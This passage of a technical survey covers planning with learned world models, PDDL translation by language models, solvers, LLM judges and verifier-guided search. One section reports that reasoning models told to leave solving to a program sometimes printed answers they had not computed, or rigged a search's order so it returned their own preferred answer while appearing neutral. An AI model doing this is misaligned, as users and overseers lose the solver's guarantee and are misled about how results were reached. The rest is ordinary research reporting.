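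Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, provide further evidence on the gap. They compared TD-MPC2 with BMPC, a variant that also trains its policy to imitate the planner, on eight tasks from each of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2, policy alone | TD-MPC2, with planner | BMPC, policy alone | BMPC, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 367 | 657 | 706 | 711 |
| HumanoidBench | 224 | 761 | 428 | 769 |
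| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Imitation nearly closed the gap on the first benchmark. On Meta-World, BMPC did better without its planner, but with three training runs per task, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Spieler and Behnke also checked TD-MPC2's value estimates on a task where a simulated dog runs. The estimates were too high early in training, though by less than Lin and colleagues had found on similar tasks, and too low by the end. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the mechanism may be more complex than a steady upward bias. The mismatch looks well established, but it doesn't always bias the estimates in the same direction.

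### When to replan if the model is wrong

Replanning at every step limits the damage from a wrong model, because each new plan starts from the real state rather than a predicted one. But it also takes a lot of computation. In *AdaReP*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how long a controller can safely keep following an old plan. Their bound on the resulting loss can grow exponentially with the number of steps between plans, because a sensitive system amplifies each deviation at the next step.

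Their method replans when the distance d between the observed and predicted states exceeds

ε₀ · exp(−α · recent average of d − β · recent sensitivity)

Sensitivity here means how far the state moves relative to the size of the action, and ε₀, α and β are settings. The controller tolerates less deviation when its predictions have been poor or when small actions have large effects. For example, a robot arm opening a door replanned more often near the hinge, where a small hand movement turns the door a long way.

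The method cut the number of model evaluations in TD-MPC2 by 54.5% on average over 30 tasks, with almost the same scores. With the method, a real robot arm succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 when it replanned at every step, and needed over 80% fewer evaluations. So most of the replanning in these tasks was unnecessary.

The rule responds to errors in the model's predictions, not to errors in the evaluator. If a plan unfolds exactly as predicted toward a state whose value Q overestimates, d stays at zero and the rule does not trigger replanning before the plan ends.

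### Planning toward a picture

Some controllers have no reward or value function. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network that learned from internet video to turn images into numerical representations. The researchers then trained a second network to predict how a robot arm's movements change those representations, using about 62 hours of robot video with no labels for the task or for success.

A user gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planner searches much as TD-MPC2's does, but it scores each sequence of movements by the distance between the predicted final representation and the representation of the goal picture. In three tests in laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm moved its hand closer to the target at every step and came within 4 cm of it.

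The distance serves as the terminal cost, so the planner optimizes resemblance to the picture as the network represents it. Two scenes can resemble each other even though only one fulfills the task, such as a hand next to a cup and a hand holding it. The distance also may not match the remaining work. To get around an obstacle, the arm may have to move away from the goal first, and a planner with a short horizon would reject that movement. Reaching through open space avoids both problems, so it is an easy test of this kind of objective.

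### Exploiting the model's errors

The optimizer's curse also affects planners with learned models, which can overrate a plan by mispredicting events as well as by misjudging their value. Gundawar and colleagues warn, for example, that if the chess wrapper predicts replies with a weak engine, a catastrophic move can look excellent because the predicted opponent fails to punish it.

One defense is to keep the planner close to the model's training data. *V-JEPA 2* limits each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in that data. Dream-MPC starts from five action sequences that the policy proposes and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that the model predicts will improve it. This takes 15 model evaluations instead of 9,216. Dream-MPC raised the average score on all three benchmarks when used with BMPC, but it scored below the original planner on all three when it started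 from TD-MPC2's weaker policy.

Spieler and Behnke tested directly for exploitation on one task, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, and found only small differences between predicted and actual returns. They suggest that short predictions and constant replanning may explain this. The result may not carry over to robots with dozens of joints.

Another defense is to penalize plans on which several value networks disagree. In the dog-running task with BMPC, disagreement tended to be higher when episode scores were lower (rank correlation −0.88) and value errors were larger (0.68). But adding the penalty to TD-MPC2's planner lowered the average score on all three benchmarks, including a drop from 761 to 166 on HumanoidBench. Nearly all of that drop came from a single task, reaching for a point, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399.

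The form of the penalty may be the cause. It multiplies the networks' average value by the spread of their values, so doubling every reward doubles the predicted return but quadruples the penalty. The reaching task has by far the largest scores of the eight tasks, and the penalty probably outweighed the reward there. This planner's choices therefore depend on the units of the reward, whereas an expected-utility maximizer's would not.

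## What happens when a language model states the problem and a classical planner solves it?

TD-MPC2 and similar controllers compare plans using a network's scores. A classical planner uses only a written list of actions, starting facts and goals, so contradictory scores can't affect its choice. But if a language model writes that list, the model's inconsistencies can change the problem the planner solves.

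### A short problem in PDDL

PDDL divides a planning problem into two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts that can hold, and what each action requires and changes. The domain file for a delivery robot might include this action:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?from)) (robot-at ?to)
               (not (charged))
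               (increase (total-cost) (minutes ?from ?to))))
```

The robot can drive from one place to another if it is at the first and a road leads to the second. Driving changes its location, leaves the battery less than fully charged, and adds the length of the trip to the total cost. Suppose the domain also lets the robot pick up or put down the parcel, which takes one minute, and recharge at a charger, which takes ten.

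The problem file describes one task:

```
(define (problem delivery)
  (:domain courier)
  (:objects store office dock)
  (:init (robot-at store) (parcel-at store) (charged)
         (road store office) (road office dock)
         (charger-at dock) (= (total-cost) 0)
         (= (minutes store office) 4)
         (= (minutes office dock) 3))
  (:goal (and (parcel-at office) (charged)))
  (:metric minimize (total-cost)))
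```

The fastest plan, which takes 19 minutes, is to pick up the parcel, drive to the office, put the parcel down, drive to the dock and recharge.

The planner treats a fact missing from the starting list as false. A fact missing from the goal may be true or false at the end, and the planner will not take any extra time to make it true, so leaving a condition out of the goal has the same effect as not caring whether it holds.

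### From a request to a plan

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. An expert writes the domain file once. For each new task, GPT-4 receives an English description, along with an example description and its correct problem file, and writes a new problem file. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, then searches for a plan, which GPT-4 translates back into English.

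The example was essential. Without it, GPT-4's file for a five-block task used a made-up fact called "empty" and left out the fact that one block was on the table.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in each of seven domains from past planning competitions. The planner had up to 200 seconds per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which each method found the cheapest plan, with the percentage for any valid plan in brackets where they reported it separately:

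| Domain | GPT-4 alone, with an example | GPT-4 with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 20 (100) |
| Stacking blocks | 15 (30) | 90 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 35 (50) | 95 (100) |
| Storing crates | 0 (25) | 85 |
| Building towers | 0 | 20 |
| Changing tires | 15 | 10 (90) |

In the cocktail and tire domains, the search for an optimal plan usually ran out of time, but a faster search that accepts any valid plan nearly always succeeded. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the other failures to faulty problem files. In the tile domain, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so no plan could reach the goal.

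Errors like these are easy to notice because the planner returns nothing. A mistake in the goal is more dangerous, since the planner will usually return a good plan for the wrong task.

### What the planner guarantees

Most classical planners are sound, meaning every plan they return is valid for the files they received, and complete, meaning they find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. Some also guarantee an optimal plan. None of these guarantees covers whether the files match what the user meant.

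For a fixed pair of files, an optimal planner is coherent in a strong sense, because it ranks every plan that reaches the goal above every plan that doesn't, and ranks the successful plans by cost. A smaller search budget can leave it without an answer but can't reverse this ranking. Some planners return a first plan quickly and then look for lower-cost ones, so extra time can only improve the result under the same ranking. AlphaZero's search lacks this property because its choice can reverse as the weight of the prior falls.

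Suppose a user asks the delivery robot to take the parcel to the office and finish fully charged. The system samples two translations from the language model. The first is the problem file above. The second is identical except that its goal omits `(charged)`.

| Plan | Time | Result | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver and stop | 6 minutes | Delivered, not fully charged | Fails | Best |
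| Deliver, drive to the dock and recharge | 19 minutes | Delivered, fully charged | Best | Valid, but 13 minutes slower |

The planner is optimal both times, and both plans are available under either file. The first choice reveals a preference for the charged robot, and the second a preference for saving 13 minutes. A trader could exploit this by taking one minute for each change of plan. Under the first file, the system would give up a minute to switch from the short plan to the long one, because the short one fails. Under the second, it would give up another minute to switch back, ending with its original plan and two minutes lost.

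Each file defines a coherent set of preferences, but the combined system's preferences can change every time the model writes a new file. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next token, makes identical files more likely but does not guarantee them. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) note in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* that repeated runs can still differ because of small numerical effects when servers process requests in batches. Even a perfectly repeatable model might translate two wordings of the same request differently.

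The system could also sample several files and use the most common goal. If the model omits the charging condition 20% of the time, independently, a majority of five samples will omit it about 6% of the time. But if an ambiguous request leads the model to omit it 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time. Voting makes the choice more consistent in both cases, but more accurate only in the first.

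### Files that parse, files with a solution and files that match the request

Both versions of the delivery problem would pass a test that checks only whether a planner can solve the file. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore compared generated files with correct ones. Their benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions with problem files from three domains (stacking blocks, moving balls and painting tiles).

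The same problem can be written in different ways, so comparing files as text would reject too many of them. Zuo and colleagues instead turn each file into a graph that links objects to the facts about them. They add to the goal any facts that must be true whenever the stated goal is reached, then check whether the objects in the two files can be matched one to one so that all the facts agree. If a request doesn't specify which block goes where, the check also accepts any suitable arrangement.

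With no examples in the prompt, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% matched the correct problem. Many files failed to match because they gave objects types, such as "block" or "room", that the supplied domain didn't use, so the low score doesn't mean that GPT-4o misunderstood three-quarters of the goals. Accuracy rose substantially when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

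Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, tested twenty models on 13,203 of the same pairs, again without examples. The best model, LLaMA-3.1-405B, produced a matching file about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of files that parsed but was among the worst at matching the correct problem, so how often a model's files parsed was a poor guide to how often they were correct. The models also got details wrong when writing actions. For example, the LLaMA models often wrote "preconditions" where PDDL requires "precondition", which made the whole action unreadable.

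Those models all predate 2025, and newer ones do much better on the same kind of task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 60 problems per condition. On Planetarium problems without examples, GPT-5.5 produced a file equivalent to the correct one on 93% of first attempts, and Opus 4.7 did so on 97%. Across the simple domains where equivalence could be checked, the final rates were 93% to 100%.

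The true error rate is unknown for the harder problems, which involve durations, quantities and costs. After repairs, both models produced files that passed every automatic check in at least 93% of cases, but only 7% to 25% had the same structure as the reference file. Correct files can fail this structural test. On the Planetarium problems without examples, all of Opus 4.7's final files were equivalent to the correct ones, but only 77% passed it.

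Still, the errors Rosa and colleagues found there include missing or incorrect metrics, and the planner uses the metric to rank plans. If a model left the metric out of the delivery problem, the planner would choose a plan without regard to how many minutes it takes.

They also had a language model critic compare each file with the request and suggest repairs. The critic's verdict matched a human check on only 13 of 24 outputs from the full pipeline. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Repairs guided by such a critic can make a file worse. In one set of problems with GPT-4.1-mini, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% after repair.

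A more direct test, which Rosa and colleagues suggest for future work, would be to try each file's plan on the other. In the delivery example, the 19-minute plan solves both files, but the 6-minute plan fails on the first, which exposes the omission. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) already scores the consistency of plans separately from whether files parse and can be solved. An engineer without a correct file could run such a test on two files generated from the same request. Like a check of Bellman errors, this would catch disagreements but not a mistake that both files share.

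### Translating only the goal

A company that tests video games can read the starting facts from the game and reuse one domain file for hundreds of tests, so the model only has to translate the goal. Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals from employees, most of whom had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. The domain provided could not express half of the goals, and the correct response to those was to say so.

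Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the goals. Each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that could not be expressed as one. These errors are the most likely to go unnoticed, because a planner may then find a valid plan for something the tester never asked for. An earlier prompt had produced many more such errors. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by explaining in the prompt why a goal might be impossible to express.

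A user might ask the system to "make the base look well defended". If the domain has no fact for looking well defended, the language model could substitute "at least five towers". The planner would then find the lowest-cost way to build five towers, perhaps all in the same corner.

### Solvers for constraints and optimization

The same division of work applies to other solvers. A constraint solver such as Z3 takes unknowns and conditions and finds values that satisfy all the conditions. An optimization solver also takes an objective, such as total travel time, and finds the values that minimize it. If the model omits the condition that one person leaves at four o'clock, the solver may schedule a meeting for half past four and still satisfy every condition it was given. If one translation minimizes travel time and another minimizes cost, the system may reverse its choice even though each solution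 is optimal for its own objective.

A language model may also do the solver's work itself. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling, logic puzzles and block stacking. Although the models were instructed to leave the solving to the program, in 85% of the attempts the model tried out or ruled out possible answers at some point in its written reasoning, and it usually reached a complete answer.

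Most programs then solved the problem from scratch. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, took at least part of the answer from the reasoning. Of these, 47 printed an answer they hadn't computed, so the solver's guarantee no longer applied. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it were correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently. Of those 84, 37 still arrived at the same wrong answer. One likely reason is that the model misread the request before it began either the reasoning or the program.

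Another 28 programs did search, but the model had set the search order or tie-breaking rule so that the search would return the model's own answer. When several answers meet the user's conditions, the program therefore returns the one the model preferred, although the choice seems to be left to the search.

Amonkar and colleagues prevented the model from copying its own answer into the program by replacing the values in the problem with placeholders and giving the real values only to the finished program. This removed 97% of the solving from the model's reasoning without reducing accuracy. It can't supply a condition that the model left out.

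### The model proposes and a checker rejects

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a different arrangement, in which the language model generates a complete plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example by running it through VAL, a program that checks plans against PDDL files. Soft critics assess matters such as style and may be language models. If a critic rejects the plan, the system sends the criticism to the language model, which generates another.

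With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a logistics domain. It solved only about 10% of the block-stacking problems when misleading names disguised them, because it rarely suggested a plausible plan. On a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded on 0.7% of tasks, ten rounds of criticism raised the success rate roughly sixfold.

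The specification behind the hard critics sets the goal in this design. The language model determines which of the plans that meet it is returned, because the loop stops at the first plan the critics accept. Nothing guarantees that this plan is optimal, or that the model will ever propose a valid one.

This can be an advantage if the specification is incomplete. Suppose the critic's file for the delivery robot omits the charging condition. The model might still include the return to the dock, because the user asked for it, and VAL would accept the plan. An optimal planner would remove those last two steps because they add 13 minutes. But the model might just as easily omit them, and the critic would accept that plan too.

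Kambhampati and colleagues also let language models help write the critics and the domain description, and have people check the results. A mistake in either has the same effect as a mistake in an LLM+P problem file.

### The model writes the search heuristic

A language model can also help a planner search faster without stating the problem. Most classical planners decide where to search next by using a heuristic, which estimates how far a given state is from the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write heuristics as Python programs. They requested 25 programs for each of eight domains, tested them on training problems and kept the best one for each domain.

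A Python planner using heuristics from DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 new problems. Fast Downward solved 324 with its best traditional heuristic, even though its C++ code runs much faster. A leading method that learns heuristics from solved problems reached 371.

R1's heuristic for stacking blocks adds 1 for each block named in the goal that is in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. The total can overestimate the work remaining, but the search still returns only valid plans, because the PDDL files determine which actions are possible and when the goal has been reached.

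The heuristic is thus a learned evaluator whose errors cannot change the goal. They can change which valid plan the search finds, because Corrêa and colleagues used a search that stops at the first one it reaches. In an elevator domain, plans found with R1's heuristic had up to 1,500 steps, while those found with a standard heuristic had at most 800. A* search with a heuristic that never overestimates the distance to the goal would return an optimal plan regardless of the heuristic's other errors.

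*GenePlan* (2026) gives the language model a larger role by having it evolve a complete planning program for each domain. The score for each problem was the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the plan found. The programs averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for Fast Downward with a 30-minute limit. The PDDL problem still specifies the goal, but the evolved program determines the plan's cost.

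### Planning without a planner

Studies of language models planning alone have quickly become outdated. Kambhampati and colleagues cited results in which about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid and reached the goal. In the tests by Vyas and colleagues, the best model produced valid plans for 16.9% of 160 problems, compared with 86.3% for a classical planner. Goebel and Zips (2025) found in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* that the best of nine models solved 63.4% of 93 problems.

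Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later updated with 2026 models, found that the best model had overtaken the planners. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, gave each model the PDDL files and no tools, and checked every plan with VAL. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a second version, random strings replaced all the names, which makes no difference to a classical planner:

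| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's success does not seem to depend mainly on remembering familiar puzzles. When random names replaced the ordinary ones, it still recognized four of the domains, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban. In the four it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names.

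The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about preparing sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Gemini solved only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Newer models would probably solve more.

These results weaken the original reason for adding a planner, which was that language models couldn't produce valid plans. A checker such as VAL can catch the invalid ones. But given enough time and memory, an optimal, complete planner can also guarantee that a plan is optimal or prove that no plan exists, which a checker can't do. In the tests by Goebel and Zips, OpenAI's o1 sometimes classified a problem as unsolvable, although Fast Downward solved all but two of the 93 problems.

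Another reason is that classical planners need less hardware and energy. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, the planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished in seconds. The language models needed clusters of graphics processors and used orders of magnitude more energy.

The formal problem is also useful when the language model does the planning. In that comparison, the PDDL files set the goal for Gemini as well as for the classical planners, and VAL needed those files to check the plans. A user who reads the delivery robot's goal before the robot sets off can notice that `(charged)` is missing. If the model goes straight from an English request to a plan, the user has to infer the goal from the plan's steps.

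## Can tree search make a language model's judgements consistent?

Many tasks, such as answering a school maths question or changing a setting in a spreadsheet, have no formal description (a PDDL file, for example) that a classical planner could use. For these tasks, researchers have built searches in which a language model proposes the next steps, predicts where they lead and scores the partial solutions. The search algorithm only selects which partial solution to extend.

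### Searching over partial solutions

The best-known early systems of this kind, Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS, date from 2023. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, built a similar search and tested it on tasks such as turning an English question into a database query. It keeps a list of partial queries with their scores and repeats these steps:

1. Take the partial query with the highest score.
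2. Ask the language model for possible next clauses.
3. Have the model complete each of the resulting queries, as a prediction of where the clause leads.
4. Ask a language model whether each completed query is correct, and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as its score. A clause gets the highest score among its completions.
5. Return the extended queries to the list, and stop once it contains a complete one.

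Because step 4 keeps the highest of several scores, the optimizer's curse applies to every clause.

Newer systems act in real software and observe the results. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, applied Monte Carlo tree search to OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. At each state of the computer, the language model proposes up to five actions, such as clicking a button. The system carries them out, and the model scores all the resulting screens together on a scale from −1 to 1. The search runs for at most 20 iterations. The baseline, Agent S3, makes three complete attempts and picks the best. All these results use GPT-5-mini:

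| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent S3, best of three attempts | 54.29% |
| Agent Alpha | 64.27% |
| Agent Alpha, scoring each screen separately | 57.96% |
| Agent Alpha, averaging values along a path | 45.42% |

Agent Alpha took 3.6 times as long on the tasks it completed, so some of its gain may come from extra computation.

The last row's result is worse than using no tree at all. Agent Alpha normally gives an action the highest value found on the paths that follow it. Tang and colleagues explain that a task needs only one successful path, and an average would mix that path's value with those of failed ones. As in board games, though, taking the maximum also passes on the scores of overrated states. Scoring screens together helps the model compare them, but the search also compares scores from different groups, and a mediocre screen may score well in a group of bad ones.

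A search on websites may be unable to undo an action, such as submitting an order. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) postpones such actions. After taking one, it discards the rest of the tree and starts again from the current page. With GPT-4o, it completed 54.6% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) lists 19.2% for a 2024 tree search with the same model, but that system differs from *WebOperator* in much more than its search.

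*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) searches without scoring states. A language model reads a short summary of every saved state, chooses one to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. After reinforcement learning, a model with 9 billion parameters solved 54.9% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The same base model solved 43.3% when trained with FoldAgent, which manages a long history without a search tree. This compares two complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing scores. Without numerical scores, which at least put all the states in one order, the model's successive choices need not follow any single order.

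### How the judgements conflict

Irrelevant details can change a model's answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of events constructed from stock returns, then computed the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a stock will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, a bettor can sell it both bets for a total of 1.10 and pay out only 1 whatever happens. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the question could increase tenfold. This matters for tree search because every branch carries its own earlier text, much of which may be irrelevant to the score.

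The order of the options also matters. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that GPT-4o tends to favor the response it sees first. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models a choice between two identical portfolios labeled A and B. Nine models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means equal treatment.

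Pairwise comparisons can form cycles even after correcting for the order in which responses are shown. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older models compare responses from three systems at a time, and averaged the results over both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three systems were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each of the three pairs. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, reasoning before answering made pairwise judgements more accurate but also more intransitive.

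A partial solution's score can also be inconsistent with the scores of its continuations. Many searches use a process reward model, a network trained to judge individual steps of reasoning. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a step that merely restates the problem is correct and can score highly, even though it brings the solution no closer. Such a score doesn't measure the chance of reaching a correct solution, so there is no reason to expect it to satisfy the Bellman equation.

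*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured how well these scores predict a correct final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect evaluator can't predict exactly which later steps the model will take. The search results are more telling. A search that always took the highest-scoring next step did no better with 20 candidates per step (71.2% accuracy) than with six (71.6%). If the scores were true values, a wider choice should have helped.

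### Do the choices fit a utility function?

Buchanan and Foster tested this with portfolios described only by an expected return and a standard deviation. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Every model scored perfectly on preferring portfolios with a higher return and a lower risk. Transitivity scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

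The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. Adding a clearly inferior portfolio shifted those odds, and scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. A search that scores sibling states together, as Agent Alpha does, may therefore rate a state differently depending on which other states the model proposed.

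Buchanan and Foster averaged each comparison over both orders of the options, so their transitivity scores describe the model with that correction applied. An agent that asks only once doesn't get the correction. They found that order changes the choice only when the options are nearly equal, but a search that compares similar next steps will often face such options.

Moral choices were less consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of scenarios each, varying the scenarios' severity and order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 cases, a model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. Only eight met a stricter standard, which required the model to follow its ranking at least nine times out of ten for every pair. GPT-5.2 did best. Its choices fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and met the stricter standard in six.

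*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a review of such tests, cites evidence that models often violate the axioms of expected utility, but less often when they reason at greater length. It also reports that GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent when dividing a budget between two goods, and more consistent than human subjects, though such simple choices leave few opportunities for contradiction. How rational a model looks therefore depends heavily on the task.

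### What planners make of a cycle

Suppose a judge compares three plans, X, Y and Z, many times in both orders. It prefers X to Y 70% of the time, Y to Z 70% of the time, and Z to X 60% of the time. A planner could run a knockout, in which two plans meet and the winner faces the third:

| First match | Its winner | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | X |
| Z against X | Z | Y |

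The plan left out of the first match always wins. Each knockout produces one winner, so someone who saw only that result would have no reason to suspect a cycle.

Another planner could fit a score to each plan. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring plan i to plan j is

1 / (1 + exp(score of j − score of i))

and chooses the scores that best explain all the comparisons. Here they come to about 0.13 for X, 0 for Y and −0.13 for Z:

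| Comparison | Judge's preference | Preference implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 70% | 53% |
| Y over Z | 70% | 53% |
| X over Z | 40% | 57% |

The fit puts X first and Z last, although the judge preferred Z to X. If all three preferences in the cycle had been 70%, the scores would have been equal, which would suggest that the judge was indifferent even though it had a preference in every pair.

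A common shortcut is to compare every plan with one baseline, but the ranking can depend on which plan is the baseline. With X as the baseline, the order is Z, X, Y. With Y it is X, Y, Z, and with Z it is Y, Z, X. Xu and colleagues found that rankings of language models also depended on the baseline.

The fitted scores make the system coherent if it stores them and uses them for every later choice among these plans. A trader could then no longer get it to trade around the cycle. But if the system fits new scores for each set of options, it will choose Z when offered only X and Z, and X when offered all three.

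Imposing an order is reasonable when the cycles are mostly noise. Xu and colleagues compared every pair of 20 language models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with a human-vote ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. They found no cycles among the 20 models after averaging over all the instructions. A search usually compares a few plans for one task, so it has far fewer judgements to average.

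### How accurate does the evaluator have to be?

Chen and colleagues compared their tree search with reranking, in which a model writes several complete solutions and an evaluator picks the best. To control the evaluator's accuracy, they computed scores from the correct answers and inverted a chosen share of the scores at random. Tree search did consistently worse than reranking when accuracy was set to 80% or lower, and began to do better at about 90%. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

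GPT-4-Turbo was the best of the real evaluators tested at telling correct programs from wrong ones. Its accuracy was about 76% on two sets of database questions and 94% on school maths. Newer models would presumably do better, but the 90% threshold may be too low for real evaluators, because their mistakes are not random and can affect a whole branch.

Cinquin and colleagues got a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter model on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Picking the highest-scoring of eight complete solutions gave 72.7% accuracy. The best beam search, which keeps the few highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, gave 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search gave 71.2%. Their differences from 72.7% were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated far more text. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution, reached only 46.0%. At least one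 of the eight complete solutions was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so a better evaluator could have raised accuracy by several percentage points without tree search.

### More search against a learned verifier

A larger search can do worse than a smaller one, or lose its advantage over simple sampling. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search, guided by a process reward model, with independent attempts. With one solution per problem, beam search solved over 20 percentage points more school maths problems than independent attempts did. With 32 solutions per problem, it solved about 5 points fewer, and on harder problems nearly 30 points fewer. These figures count a problem as solved if any of the solutions is correct, so they measure the effect of discarding candidates during the search, not the quality of its final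 choice. In 77% to 89% of the failures analyzed, the search had generated a step that could lead to a correct solution, but the verifier ranked it too low.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a maximum useful beam width, beyond which the harm from overrated candidates outweighs the benefit of having more candidates to choose from. This maximum grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the quality advantage of correct paths and σ is the noise in the scores, so halving the noise quadruples the exponent. When the score was the language model's own probability for the text, the maximum width was 1, so search never helped.

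Fadeeva and colleagues reduce this risk by making the search less greedy. Their method samples a next step from the language model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the verifier's scores. It builds several solutions this way and takes a vote on the answer. Ideally, each solution would appear with a probability proportional to P · V^α, where P is the language model's probability, V is the verifier's score and α sets the verifier's weight. This has the same form as the swapped-divergence policy described earlier, p · exp(Q/λ), with log V as the value and α as 1/λ. The search therefore balances the verifier's scores against the model's own probabilities. It was more accurate on average than beam search and the other methods they tried.

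Even without a tree, a verifier's mistakes limit what more attempts can achieve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that makes N attempts and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The probability of submitting a correct answer is

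(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose 20% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.18 and s is 0.26. With 20 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 99%, but the chance of submitting a correct one is only 69%, and further attempts barely raise it. On a harder problem, where 2% of attempts are correct, the chance of submitting a correct answer with the same verifier has a limit of about 16%.

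Adding more judges doesn't always raise this limit. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges, so a majority vote would accept those answers.

### Checkers that do not rely on judgement

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, a equals s and the limit is 100% for any problem the model can sometimes solve. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, comes close to this because it verifies every step by fixed logical rules, however convincing the proof looks. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question, as with a PDDL file.

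Learned proof verifiers require much more caution. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) stops searching when a proof passes all 16 checks, eight by each of two language models. In an audit of 300 proofs, lowering the requirement to 14 passes raised the rate of false acceptances from about 1% to 17%. The lower threshold let in one more incorrect proof for every additional correct one.

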